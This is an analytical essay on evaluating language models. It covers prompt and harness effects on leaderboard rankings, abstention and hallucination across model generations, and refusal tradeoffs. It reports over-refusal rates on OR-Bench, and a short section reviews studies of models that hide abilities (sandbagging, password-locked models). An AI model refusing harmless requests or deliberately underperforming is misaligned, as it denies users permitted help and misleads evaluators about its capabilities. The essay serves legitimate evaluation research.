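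*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that the formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low. This is because the formula allows the same prompt to come up twice, so the three tries in the example may include only two different prompts. Averaging over every set of three different prompts removes the bias and gives 65.5. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. An estimator with a small bias can still rank models well if it varies less from sample to sample.

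Both versions of the formula assume that the tries are random and independent. Someone who tunes by hand learns from each attempt, so ten attempts by an expert may produce far better results than ten random ones. The formula also cannot predict results for more tries than the evaluator has made.

### Rankings that change when prompts are tuned

Most public leaderboards give every model the same prompt. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) re-ran seven benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation suite, on six models released in 2024 and 2025. It compared HELM's standard prompt with four alternatives, two of which used automatic searches for good examples or instructions. With each model's best prompt, average accuracy rose by about six percentage points and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

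Most of the improvement came from adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to HELM's standard prompt, which raised average accuracy from 61.4% to 66.2%. The automatic searches then added almost nothing. The standard prompt had therefore favoured o3 Mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering even when not asked to. On MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculations, o3 Mini beat Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% under the standard prompt. With the best prompt for each, the scores were 34.7% and 35.3%.

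Some of the changes in ranking are more convincing than others. Each result comes from a single run, and Aali and colleagues seem to have picked each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, a general reasoning test, Claude overtook o3 Mini by only 2.2 points, with margins of error of about 2.4 and 3.1 points. The change on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is clearer. GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7%, overtaking Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed at about 84%.

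Tuning only one model can also make a comparison misleading. On an instruction-following test, a tuned prompt raised the small model Qwen3 4B from 65.4% to 78.8%, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on the public leaderboard. Aali and colleagues use this result to illustrate how competitive a small model can appear with a better prompt. DeepSeek-R1's prompt was not tuned in the same way, so the scores don't show that the two models are equally capable.

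In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts separately for each of five models on eight datasets, three public and five from the software company SAP. They compared the model rankings before and after optimization with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Tau averaged 0.23, so roughly four in ten pairs of models changed order. On GSM8K, the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, moved into first place.

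Those figures probably overstate how much tuning helps reveal the models' true order. Kendall's tau counts a swap between two nearly tied models as heavily as any other, and Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the searches to see how much the results varied by chance. They also withheld the models' names, so other researchers can't easily check the results. Some models did worse on the test questions after tuning, even though the search accepted a new instruction only if it raised the score on a set of validation questions.

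When developers choose their own prompts, a model's place on a leaderboard can depend as much on how well they searched for a prompt as on the model itself. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined this for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Any model in the study, even the one that ranked last with default prompts, could rank first if it got its best prompt and the others got their worst. No honest evaluator would do that, but the ranking also changed when one model got its best prompt and the others kept their defaults.

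### One model on two harnesses

Prompt wording may matter less for newer models that reason without being asked, since o3 Mini gained only 2.3 points from its best prompt. Other parts of the set-up can still have a large effect. In September 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. A model's score depends on how efficiently it solves the games compared with people.

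The set-ups differ in their harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs (rounded here to the nearest $100):

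| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

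The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At matching settings, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 points. Every Provider Adapter run also cost less than every Standard run, so on a plot of score against cost, the Provider Adapter results dominate. Without labels, the two sets of points would look like results from two different models.

OpenAI had already investigated the cause with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about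 a sixth. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra fit the same explanation.

The harness gap also produced an unfair comparison between the two models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so it still leads by a lot under equal conditions. Sol's score with the Provider Adapter on the same games is unknown. If it tripled, as it nearly did on the public games, it would be about 23%, and most of the gap between the models would remain.

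Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model with a published score of 30.16%. Because this is a vendor's figure for its own product, it would need an independent test on games the vendor had not seen. If such a test confirmed it, Astra's lead over Opus 5 would reflect differences between their harnesses more than differences between the models.

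ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately because the Standard harness compares models through a shared interface, while the Provider Adapter measures each model with the features its developer built for it.

### Rules for equal effort

Using the same prompt and harness for every model takes little effort and is easy for others to repeat. It can also encourage developers to make models that work without special treatment. HELM used generic prompts partly because its designers wanted models that did not need "model-specific incantations", as Aali and colleagues note. But using the same prompt favours whichever model it happens to suit, as HELM's prompt suited o3 Mini.

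Reusing an old model's prompt makes this worse. If a company spends a year refining a prompt for one model and then uses it to test a new one, the new model has had no tuning. Suppose both models would score 50, 52, 55, 60 and 70 on five prompts, but a prompt's score on one model is unrelated to its score on the other. The old model's best prompt gives it 70, while the new model's expected score with that prompt is 57.4, the average of the five. The company would see an average drop of more than 12 points after switching, even though the models are equally capable. Sadjoli and colleagues did not test whether a prompt tuned for one model works for another, so we can't tell from their results how large this handicap is in practice.

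An equal search budget avoids that problem but favours models whose results vary widely between prompts, because each try can improve their results more. The choice of unit for the budget also favours some models. A fixed number of tries favours models that use more computing per answer, while a fixed sum of money favours cheap ones. A fixed number of hours of human work favours the model the evaluators already know, since they start with a better idea of what works.

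The remaining option is to tune each model until the gains stop. This should come closest to each model's real curve, and it suits tests for dangerous abilities, where the main worry is underestimating a model. It is also expensive, and evaluators often stop because they have run out of ideas, which tends to happen sooner with a model they care less about. Gains can also slow and then pick up again. In Aali and colleagues' study, putting the standard instruction into a new template raised average accuracy by only 0.9 points, and adding a request for reasoning then raised it by another 4.8, so an evaluator who stopped after the first change would have missed most of the improvement.

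An equal budget is usually the best of these rules for comparing two curves, provided the evaluator also checks whether both models were still improving when the budget ran out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates scoring from how a model produces its answers in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way, but how far they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn. The guidance covers capability tests, not tests of refusals or behavioural tendencies, but the same distinction is useful for those too.

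### A protocol for comparing models

A fair comparison could go as follows:

1. Choose the measure in advance, such as the hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate, and use the same grader for every model.
2. Set a budget for each model in tries, computing cost and hours of human work.
3. Divide the test items into a handful for exploration, a set for tuning and a set for the final result, with no overlap.
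4. Run every model once with a common prompt, as a baseline.
5. Search for better settings on the tuning items, and record every attempt, including failures.
6. Plot each model's best tuning score against the effort spent so far.
7. Run the chosen settings once on the final items.
8. Give the older model the same search with current methods, even if good results for it already exist.

As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. That split may leave too few test items to compare error rates. If an evaluator keeps 100 of 400 harmful requests for the final test, a measured hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. Variants of one case should also stay in the same set. Splitting the 16 versions of an asthma vignette between the sets, for example, would let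 an evaluator tune on items nearly identical to those in the final test.

The plot in the sixth step shows how reliable a ranking is. If both lines have been flat for a long time, more effort probably won't change the order. If the trailing model was still improving when the budget ran out, the evaluator should extend the search for both models or report that the result holds only at this budget. Dodge and colleagues' formula can smooth the plot if the tries were chosen at random.

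Re-running the older model with current methods shows how much of the improvement in scores came from better elicitation. Suppose last year's model scored 60% with last year's methods, and this year's scores 75% with current ones. If the older model reaches 68% with current methods, eight of the 15 points came from better elicitation. Evaluators can't always re-run the older model, because developers withdraw old models, as happened with the January version of ChatGPT Health. If evaluators keep full records of the earlier elicitation, they can at least see how much effort it involved.

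The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends several of the same habits. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into the tuning, and report both positive and negative results. They also look for gross failures, such as a model misusing a tool, and try to exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. The institute cites research estimating that the gains from elicitation are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A difference in elicitation effort on that scale could easily be mistaken for a difference in training. The protocol is mainly for finding the upper limit of what one model can do, so a comparison between models also needs the matched budgets.

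### Testing whether a search finds a known ability

A flat line on the plot shows that the search has stopped finding improvements, but the model may still have abilities that the search can't reach. Researchers can test a search method on models trained to hide an ability, because they know what the method should recover. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability, but that recovery was less reliable without them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that brief training recovered hidden abilities more reliably than prompting, though it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything.

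A failed prompt search is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The success of brief training is encouraging, but both results come from artificial cases. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities hidden in this way may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for other reasons.

Training also changes what the evaluator measures, because even a briefly retrained model has its own tradeoff curve. Its results show what someone with access to the model's weights could achieve and count towards the training frontier. They belong on a separate plot from results that any user could get by changing a prompt.

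### The default and the best case

One objection to searching for each model's best result is that hardly any user will see it, because most people never tune a prompt. A patient who asks a chatbot about an asthma attack gets whatever the product gives by default, even if a better instruction would have produced the right advice.

That is a good reason to publish the default result, which may be the only result that matters to someone choosing a product to use as it comes. But the developer can't tell from it whether a better prompt would be enough or the model needs retraining. Searching for the best result helps answer that question.

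A benchmark's default settings may differ from those users encounter. OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness tested a set-up its customers don't use, because its products keep the model's reasoning and summarise long conversations. The International Network treats typical performance as a legitimate aim with its own requirements. An evaluator who wants to measure it has to reproduce the product's real instructions, tools and settings, not just skip the tuning.

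Some users tune their models. Sadjoli and colleagues describe prompt optimisation as common practice in industry, and a company choosing a model for one task will want to know how well each performs after tuning. People with harmful aims may also put in a great deal of effort, and the AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to estimate what groups with different skills and computing resources could get out of a model. The right amount of effort depends on whose use the evaluator wants to predict, and may range from a single plain question for a casual user to months of work for a well-funded group.

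## Factual errors and abstention across model generations

When a language model doesn't have the answer to a factual question, it can admit this or produce a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with two of the company's smaller models. OpenAI had run both on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each have a single correct answer:

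| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points ahead on accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI attributes this to o4-mini guessing when it was uncertain, and the figures are consistent with that explanation. If both models could answer the same questions, then of the 51 extra answers o4-mini gave per 100 questions, 2 were right and 49 were wrong.

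Abstaining at random would not have produced the newer model's result. If o4-mini had withheld about half of its answers at random, leaving 48 per 100 questions, about 12 would have been right and 36 wrong. The newer model gave the same number of answers, with 22 right and 26 wrong.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, argues that the usual test scoring encourages this kind of guessing. Under accuracy scoring, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

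Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains falsehoods. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

The scoring argument is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how strongly leaderboards influence developers. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA's questions even though guessing could have earned it points, so the incentive to guess can't be overwhelming. The evidence that rewards matter during training is better. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave abstentions the same reward as wrong answers, their model answered nearly every question.

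Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model trained only to imitate text will make some factual errors, even if the text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, for example, they expect such a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain on those questions instead of answering them incorrectly.

### Stating a confidence target

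The researchers propose adding an instruction to existing benchmarks that tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds t. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 75%, but its formula gives 3. Setting t to 0 gives ordinary accuracy scoring.

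Applying these penalties to the SimpleQA results reverses the ranking almost immediately:

| Confidence target | Penalty | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |

(Points are per 100 questions.)

gpt-5-thinking-mini moves ahead once the penalty exceeds 2/49 of a point, which corresponds to a target of about 4%. At a target of 50%, however, it still scores less than a program that never answers. This is slightly unfair to both models, because nobody had told them about the penalty. If the instructions leave the penalty out, a model has to settle on one level of caution, which can't suit every penalty. Stating the target lets the same model answer more freely at 50% and more cautiously at 90%.

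Running a model at several targets would also produce a tradeoff curve from the model's own decisions, without an outside threshold. Kalai and colleagues suggest this as an audit of what they call behavioral calibration but leave open whether existing models would pass. Moon's small models hardly reacted to a stated threshold, but larger models with reasoning followed stated costs in the triage experiments, so the audit may work better on them.

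### Three measures from AA-Omniscience

A longer series of results comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the four counts, the measures are:

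accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Other researchers use the term differently. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% of all questions wrong, which is the figure OpenAI uses. The same results give 33% by the AA-Omniscience formula (26/78) and 54% as a share of the answers given (26/48), which is the risk on a risk–coverage curve.

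The index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 50%. A program that always abstained would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the original paper. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty.

### Successive models in one set of results

Artificial Analysis sometimes revises its figures, so comparisons are safest within one edition. In an edition from early March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives rates precise enough to recover the counts:

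| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,340 | 3,198 | 462 | 87.4% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 3,354 | 2,406 | 240 | 90.9% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,315 | 1,339 | 1,346 | 49.9% | 32.9 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2,439 | 2,924 | 637 | 82.1% | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 2,255 | 1,922 | 1,823 | 51.3% | 5.6 |
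| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 2,628 | 2,688 | 684 | 79.7% | −1.0 |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, correct answers rose by 1,014 and wrong answers fell by 792. The hallucination rate still rose from 87.4% to 90.9%, because the newer model abstained on a smaller share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

Across OpenAI's models, correct and wrong answers both fell and then rose. GPT-5.1 gave 1,002 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 and only 184 fewer correct ones. GPT-5.2 then gave 373 more correct answers than GPT-5.1 and 766 more wrong ones. At these settings, GPT-5.2 scores higher than GPT-5.1 if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and lower if the penalty is larger.

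The same edition includes GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort, which allows a rough comparison. At that setting, GPT-5.2 answered 2,264 questions correctly and 2,263 incorrectly, while GPT-5.1 answered 2,255 correctly and 1,922 incorrectly. GPT-5.1 therefore made fewer errors at about the same accuracy, although another prompt might have reduced GPT-5.2's errors.

### The two Gemini models

Almost all of the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro is in how they handled questions they couldn't answer correctly. Their accuracy was 55.9% and 55.25%, a gap of 39 questions in 6,000, which could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1,067 fewer wrong answers.

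The hallucination rate fell by 41 percentage points. When the newer model came out in February 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a fall of 38 points, which would put the older model at about 88% instead of 90.9%. This three-point difference doesn't affect the comparison much. The older model's other results also changed between editions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an index of 13 at the model's launch, and the March figure was 15.8.

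Counting only responses that the grader marked correct or incorrect, Gemini 3 Pro gave 5,760 answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 4,654. Suppose Google had simply made the older model withhold 1,106 of its answers at random. Since 3,354 of the 5,760 were correct, the expected loss of correct answers would have been

1,106 × 3,354 / 5,760 ≈ 644.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3,354 | 2,406 |
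| Gemini 3 Pro after withholding 1,106 answers at random | about 2,710 | about 1,944 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,315 | 1,339 |

The newer model lost 39 correct answers instead of 644. To match the newer model's number of wrong answers by abstaining at random, the older model would have had to withhold 44% of its answers. It would have lost about 1,490 correct ones, and its accuracy would have dropped to 31%.

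Gemini 3.1 Pro is much more likely to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong than to have learned many new facts and abstained at random. It answered 4,654 questions and got 71% of them right. If it had abstained at random, it would have got about 71% of all the questions right by answering every one. No model in the March edition got more than 56% right, and the best in September got 67%.

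### What a sweep of Gemini 3 Pro could settle

The newer model's selective abstention doesn't show that Google made it better at telling good answers from bad ones. Gemini 3 Pro may already have had much the same information about which of its answers were doubtful, but answered anyway. If so, a threshold on its confidence would have achieved most of the improvement without retraining.

To match the newer model, a new confidence threshold would have to withhold 1,067 of Gemini 3 Pro's 2,406 wrong answers (44%) but only 39 of its 3,354 correct ones (1.2%). If confidence in right and wrong answers followed normal distributions of equal variance, that would require an AUROC of about 0.93. Asaria and colleagues got 0.73 to 0.86 from log-probabilities, although their models were far smaller. I therefore doubt that a new threshold explains the whole gain, but it could explain a large part.

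The net loss of 39 may also be the result of larger changes in both directions. If Gemini 3.1 Pro learned the answers to 300 more questions in training, it could have withheld 339 answers that the older model got right and still had only 39 fewer correct answers. The older model's confidence would then have to be less precise to explain the abstentions, and new knowledge would explain the rest of the change. Comparing the two models question by question would show how many answers changed from wrong to right.

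A sweep of the older model would test the threshold explanation directly:

1. Run Gemini 3 Pro on the same questions and record a confidence score for each answer, such as its stated confidence or the agreement among several samples.
2. Withhold the least confident answers until 4,654 remain.
3. Count how many of the remaining answers are correct.
4. Repeat at other levels of coverage, and trace Gemini 3.1 Pro's curve with the same kinds of score and the same effort.

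If about 3,315 of the older model's remaining answers were correct, it already had enough information to match the newer one at that coverage. A count near 2,710 would mean the score was no better than chance at picking out errors. If one score does poorly, another might still do better, so the evaluator should try several. They could also prompt the model with different confidence targets. AA-Omniscience's ordinary prompt already invites models to admit ignorance, yet Gemini 3 Pro left at most 240 questions unanswered, so an explicit penalty for wrong answers might work better.

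Artificial Analysis has publicly released only 10% of the questions, chosen so that models score about the same on them as on the full set. The two possible outcomes differ by about 10 percentage points of accuracy, or 60 questions out of 600, which is enough to detect.

Nobody appears to have published such a sweep. Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning effort, where it got 2,824 questions right and 2,695 wrong. At high effort it got more right and fewer wrong, so the effort setting changed more than the model's readiness to answer. Comparing the two settings therefore can't show how Gemini 3 Pro would have done if it had withheld its least confident answers.

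### From GPT-5.5 to Gemini 4

Artificial Analysis reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy with 57%, one point ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Gains since then have been larger. A September edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and an index of 43. The index is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answered about 24% of questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions it did not answer correctly, was therefore about 73%.

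Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is much higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50%, mostly because the two rates have different denominators. The denominator counts only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Fable 5.1 had far fewer of these because it got 12 percentage points more questions right. The two models got nearly the same share of all questions wrong (22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro).

GPT-6 Astra led the September index with 44. It wasn't among the top three for accuracy, and the third-highest accuracy was 65%, so it got at most about 65% of questions right and 22% wrong. Its index was nearly equal to Fable 5.1's, so it probably abstained a little more often than Fable 5.1 did.

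MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. A model that small presumably can answer few of the questions correctly and declines nearly all of them. OpenAI points out that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. For example, a model that can't process Māori at all can decline every question in that language, while a model with some ability in Māori has to assess each question separately.

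Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index with 54 and has a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right, and its index of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong.

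Fable 5.1 is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point, and Carbon is better above that. To move Fable 5.1 to Carbon's operating point, a confidence threshold would have to withhold about 17 of every 22 wrong answers but only 9 of every 68 right ones. It is not known whether Fable 5.1's confidence separates right from wrong answers well enough to do this, and the same is true of Gemini 3 Pro.

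Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the new edition, at 4%, but it isn't in the top three of the index, so its accuracy can't be above about 49%. Carbon's accuracy is at least nine percentage points higher, with a hallucination rate seven points higher.

### Equal results without equal knowledge

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, report a pair of models that look like an even cleaner case. Their test picks random people, places, works and other subjects from Wikidata, a large public database, and asks for a short overview that includes three particular facts. A filter first compares each response with the subject's Wikipedia description. It classifies the response as aligned with the description, hallucinated or abstained:

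| | Aligned | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.80% | 30.00% | 31.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.80% | 58.67% | 2.53% |

Robertson and colleagues infer from the equal alignment that the two models have equal knowledge, and they attribute Llama's lower hallucination rate to its abstaining more often. But equal alignment would reflect equal knowledge only if Llama had abstained almost only on subjects it lacked knowledge of. If its abstentions were random, 56% of its responses would have been aligned had it answered everything, compared with about 40% for Gemma. Llama may therefore have more knowledge than Gemma but have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly. The filter adds uncertainty, since it agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time.

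A second check counts how many of the three requested facts appear correctly in the aligned responses. Llama got 52% of them wrong and Gemma 51.7%, which supports the view that their knowledge is similar. Llama's overall accuracy score was still higher, at 28.9% against Gemma's 19.5%, mostly because an abstention gets one of the three available points. The published rates imply that correct facts contributed about 18 to 19 percentage points to each model's score, while abstentions added about 10 for Llama and 1 for Gemma.

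In the same results, abstention looks much less selective for a pair of models from successive OpenAI generations. GPT-4.1 mini almost never abstained, and 78% of its responses were aligned and 22% hallucinated. GPT-5 mini abstained on half the questions, leaving 46% aligned and 4% hallucinated. If the two models had the same knowledge, about 64% of the additional abstentions replaced responses that would have been aligned, compared with about 78% if GPT-5 mini had abstained at random. The same calculation gives only 4% for the Gemini pair, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

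Robertson and colleagues also warn that models become less useful when they abstain too much. They suggest that a model that declines to answer should at least direct the user to reliable information.

### Long conversations

Abstentions are fairly easy to count when questions are short, but people often ask for explanations that contain many claims. *HalluHard* (2026) tests such explanations with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions from a simulated user. A claim counts as a hallucination if its reference fails a check or the source doesn't support what the model wrote.

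Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking had a rate of 38.2% with search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Search gives a model new information, which can improve the tradeoff curve by reducing errors without more abstention. But a model might also make fewer claims when it searches, and the hallucination rate alone can't separate the two effects.

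A newer model with a lower hallucination rate may be better at avoiding errors, or it may just write less. Suppose an older model makes 20 claims in a conversation, 6 of them unsupported, and its successor makes 5 claims, 1 of them unsupported. The hallucination rate falls from 30% to 20%, but the user gets 4 supported claims instead of 14.

An evaluator could test whether the newer model's lower hallucination rate reflects a better model by having each model attach a confidence score to every claim, then deleting the least confident claims step by step. Plotting the share of unsupported claims against the number of supported claims that remain would produce a curve for each model. If the older model's unsupported share fell to the newer model's 20% while more than 4 supported claims remained, the newer model's lower rate would not be evidence that it is better.

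## Refusals and sycophancy after retraining and across generations

Refusals and sycophancy (giving way to a user who is wrong) each have an opposite error, just as false answers do. The opposite of sycophancy, for example, is ignoring a user who has caught a real mistake. Developers often retrain a model to correct one of these errors. If the next release makes that error less often, it may be better at telling when to refuse or give way, or it may only have become more or less ready to do so in general.

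### How model families moved on OR-Bench

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) measured how often 32 models from eight families refused harmless and harmful requests. They had a language model with few safety restrictions write harmful requests, then rewrite each one into five that sound dangerous but aren't. Three other models voted on which rewrites were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard set of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. The researchers added 600 harmful requests to identify models that answer everything.

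Models that refused more of the harmful requests also refused more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Cui and colleagues conclude that most models simply trade one error for the other. Refusals of the hard harmless prompts changed a great deal between releases:

| Family | Earlier release | Middle release | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.4% (March 2023) | 38.4% (June 2023) | 12.7% (January 2024) |
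| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 96.0% (Llama 2) | 37.7% (Llama 3) | 3.0% (Llama 3.1) |
| Claude | 99.8% (2.1) | 91.0% (3 Opus) | 43.8% (3.5 Sonnet) |
| Gemini Pro | 9.7% (1.0) | – | 88.0% (1.5) |

The last GPT-3.5 Turbo release refused only 62% of the harmful requests, and the newer Llama models also answered more of them than Llama 2 had. Gemini changed in the opposite direction, refusing more of both harmful and harmless requests. All three changes could be moves along a curve. But GPT-4's January 2024 preview refused 12.1% of the hard set, almost the same as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Cui and colleagues found GPT-4 much safer on harmful requests. GPT-4 therefore had the better curve at that false-alarm rate.

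The system prompt test is better evidence of a tradeoff than the correlation, because it held each model fixed. An instruction to be safe as well as helpful raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate by about 35 points on harmful requests and 55 points on harmless ones. The rates started at 62% and 12.7%, so they would have ended near 97% and 68%. If the variances are equal, d′ is about 1.4 both with and without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have moved the model along one curve. Mistral Large's refusal rate rose by about 20 points on harmful requests and only about 10 points on harmless ones, so how much harmless refusals rose relative to harmful ones varied a lot between models.

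Two features of the hard set complicate comparisons over time. It consists of prompts that models of the day had refused, which inflates those models' refusal rates. Llama 3.1 came out after OR-Bench first appeared and was probably not used to select the prompts, which may account for some of the fall to 3.0%. Some prompts may also be mislabeled. Cui and colleagues' estimates imply that up to 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are harmful, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, which is more than the whole hard set. Models are especially likely to refuse harmful prompts, so some of the refusals counted as false may have been correct.

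A model's refusal rate may include refusals made by a separate classifier. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a classifier blocked 17.4% of OR-Bench's hard prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the refusals therefore came from the classifier, which Anthropic could presumably adjust without retraining the model.

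### An audit in which the correlation disappeared

Two years later, in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that led to unsafe output. They collected more than seven million responses to four sets of prompts, and two AI judges labelled each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They conclude that knowing one rate gives essentially no information about the other.

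Part of the disagreement with OR-Bench probably comes from the scoring. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of harmful requests, whereas the audit also credits safe answers to them. One model, Airavata-7B, also has a large effect on the result. It refused 40.7% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still produced unsafe output for 11.7% of the harmful ones. Across 19 of the audited models, the correlation on OR-Bench is −0.02 with Airavata and −0.41 without it. The correlation among the remaining 18 models could be chance, but it is also consistent with a moderate tradeoff among them.

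The audit also compares refusals of prompts about different demographic groups, which requires an adjustment for the composition of the test. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 30% of those about another, the model refuses 66% and 34% of them, which looks like unequal treatment. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore calculate

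adjusted refusal rate = Σ P(refusal | group, type) × P(type),

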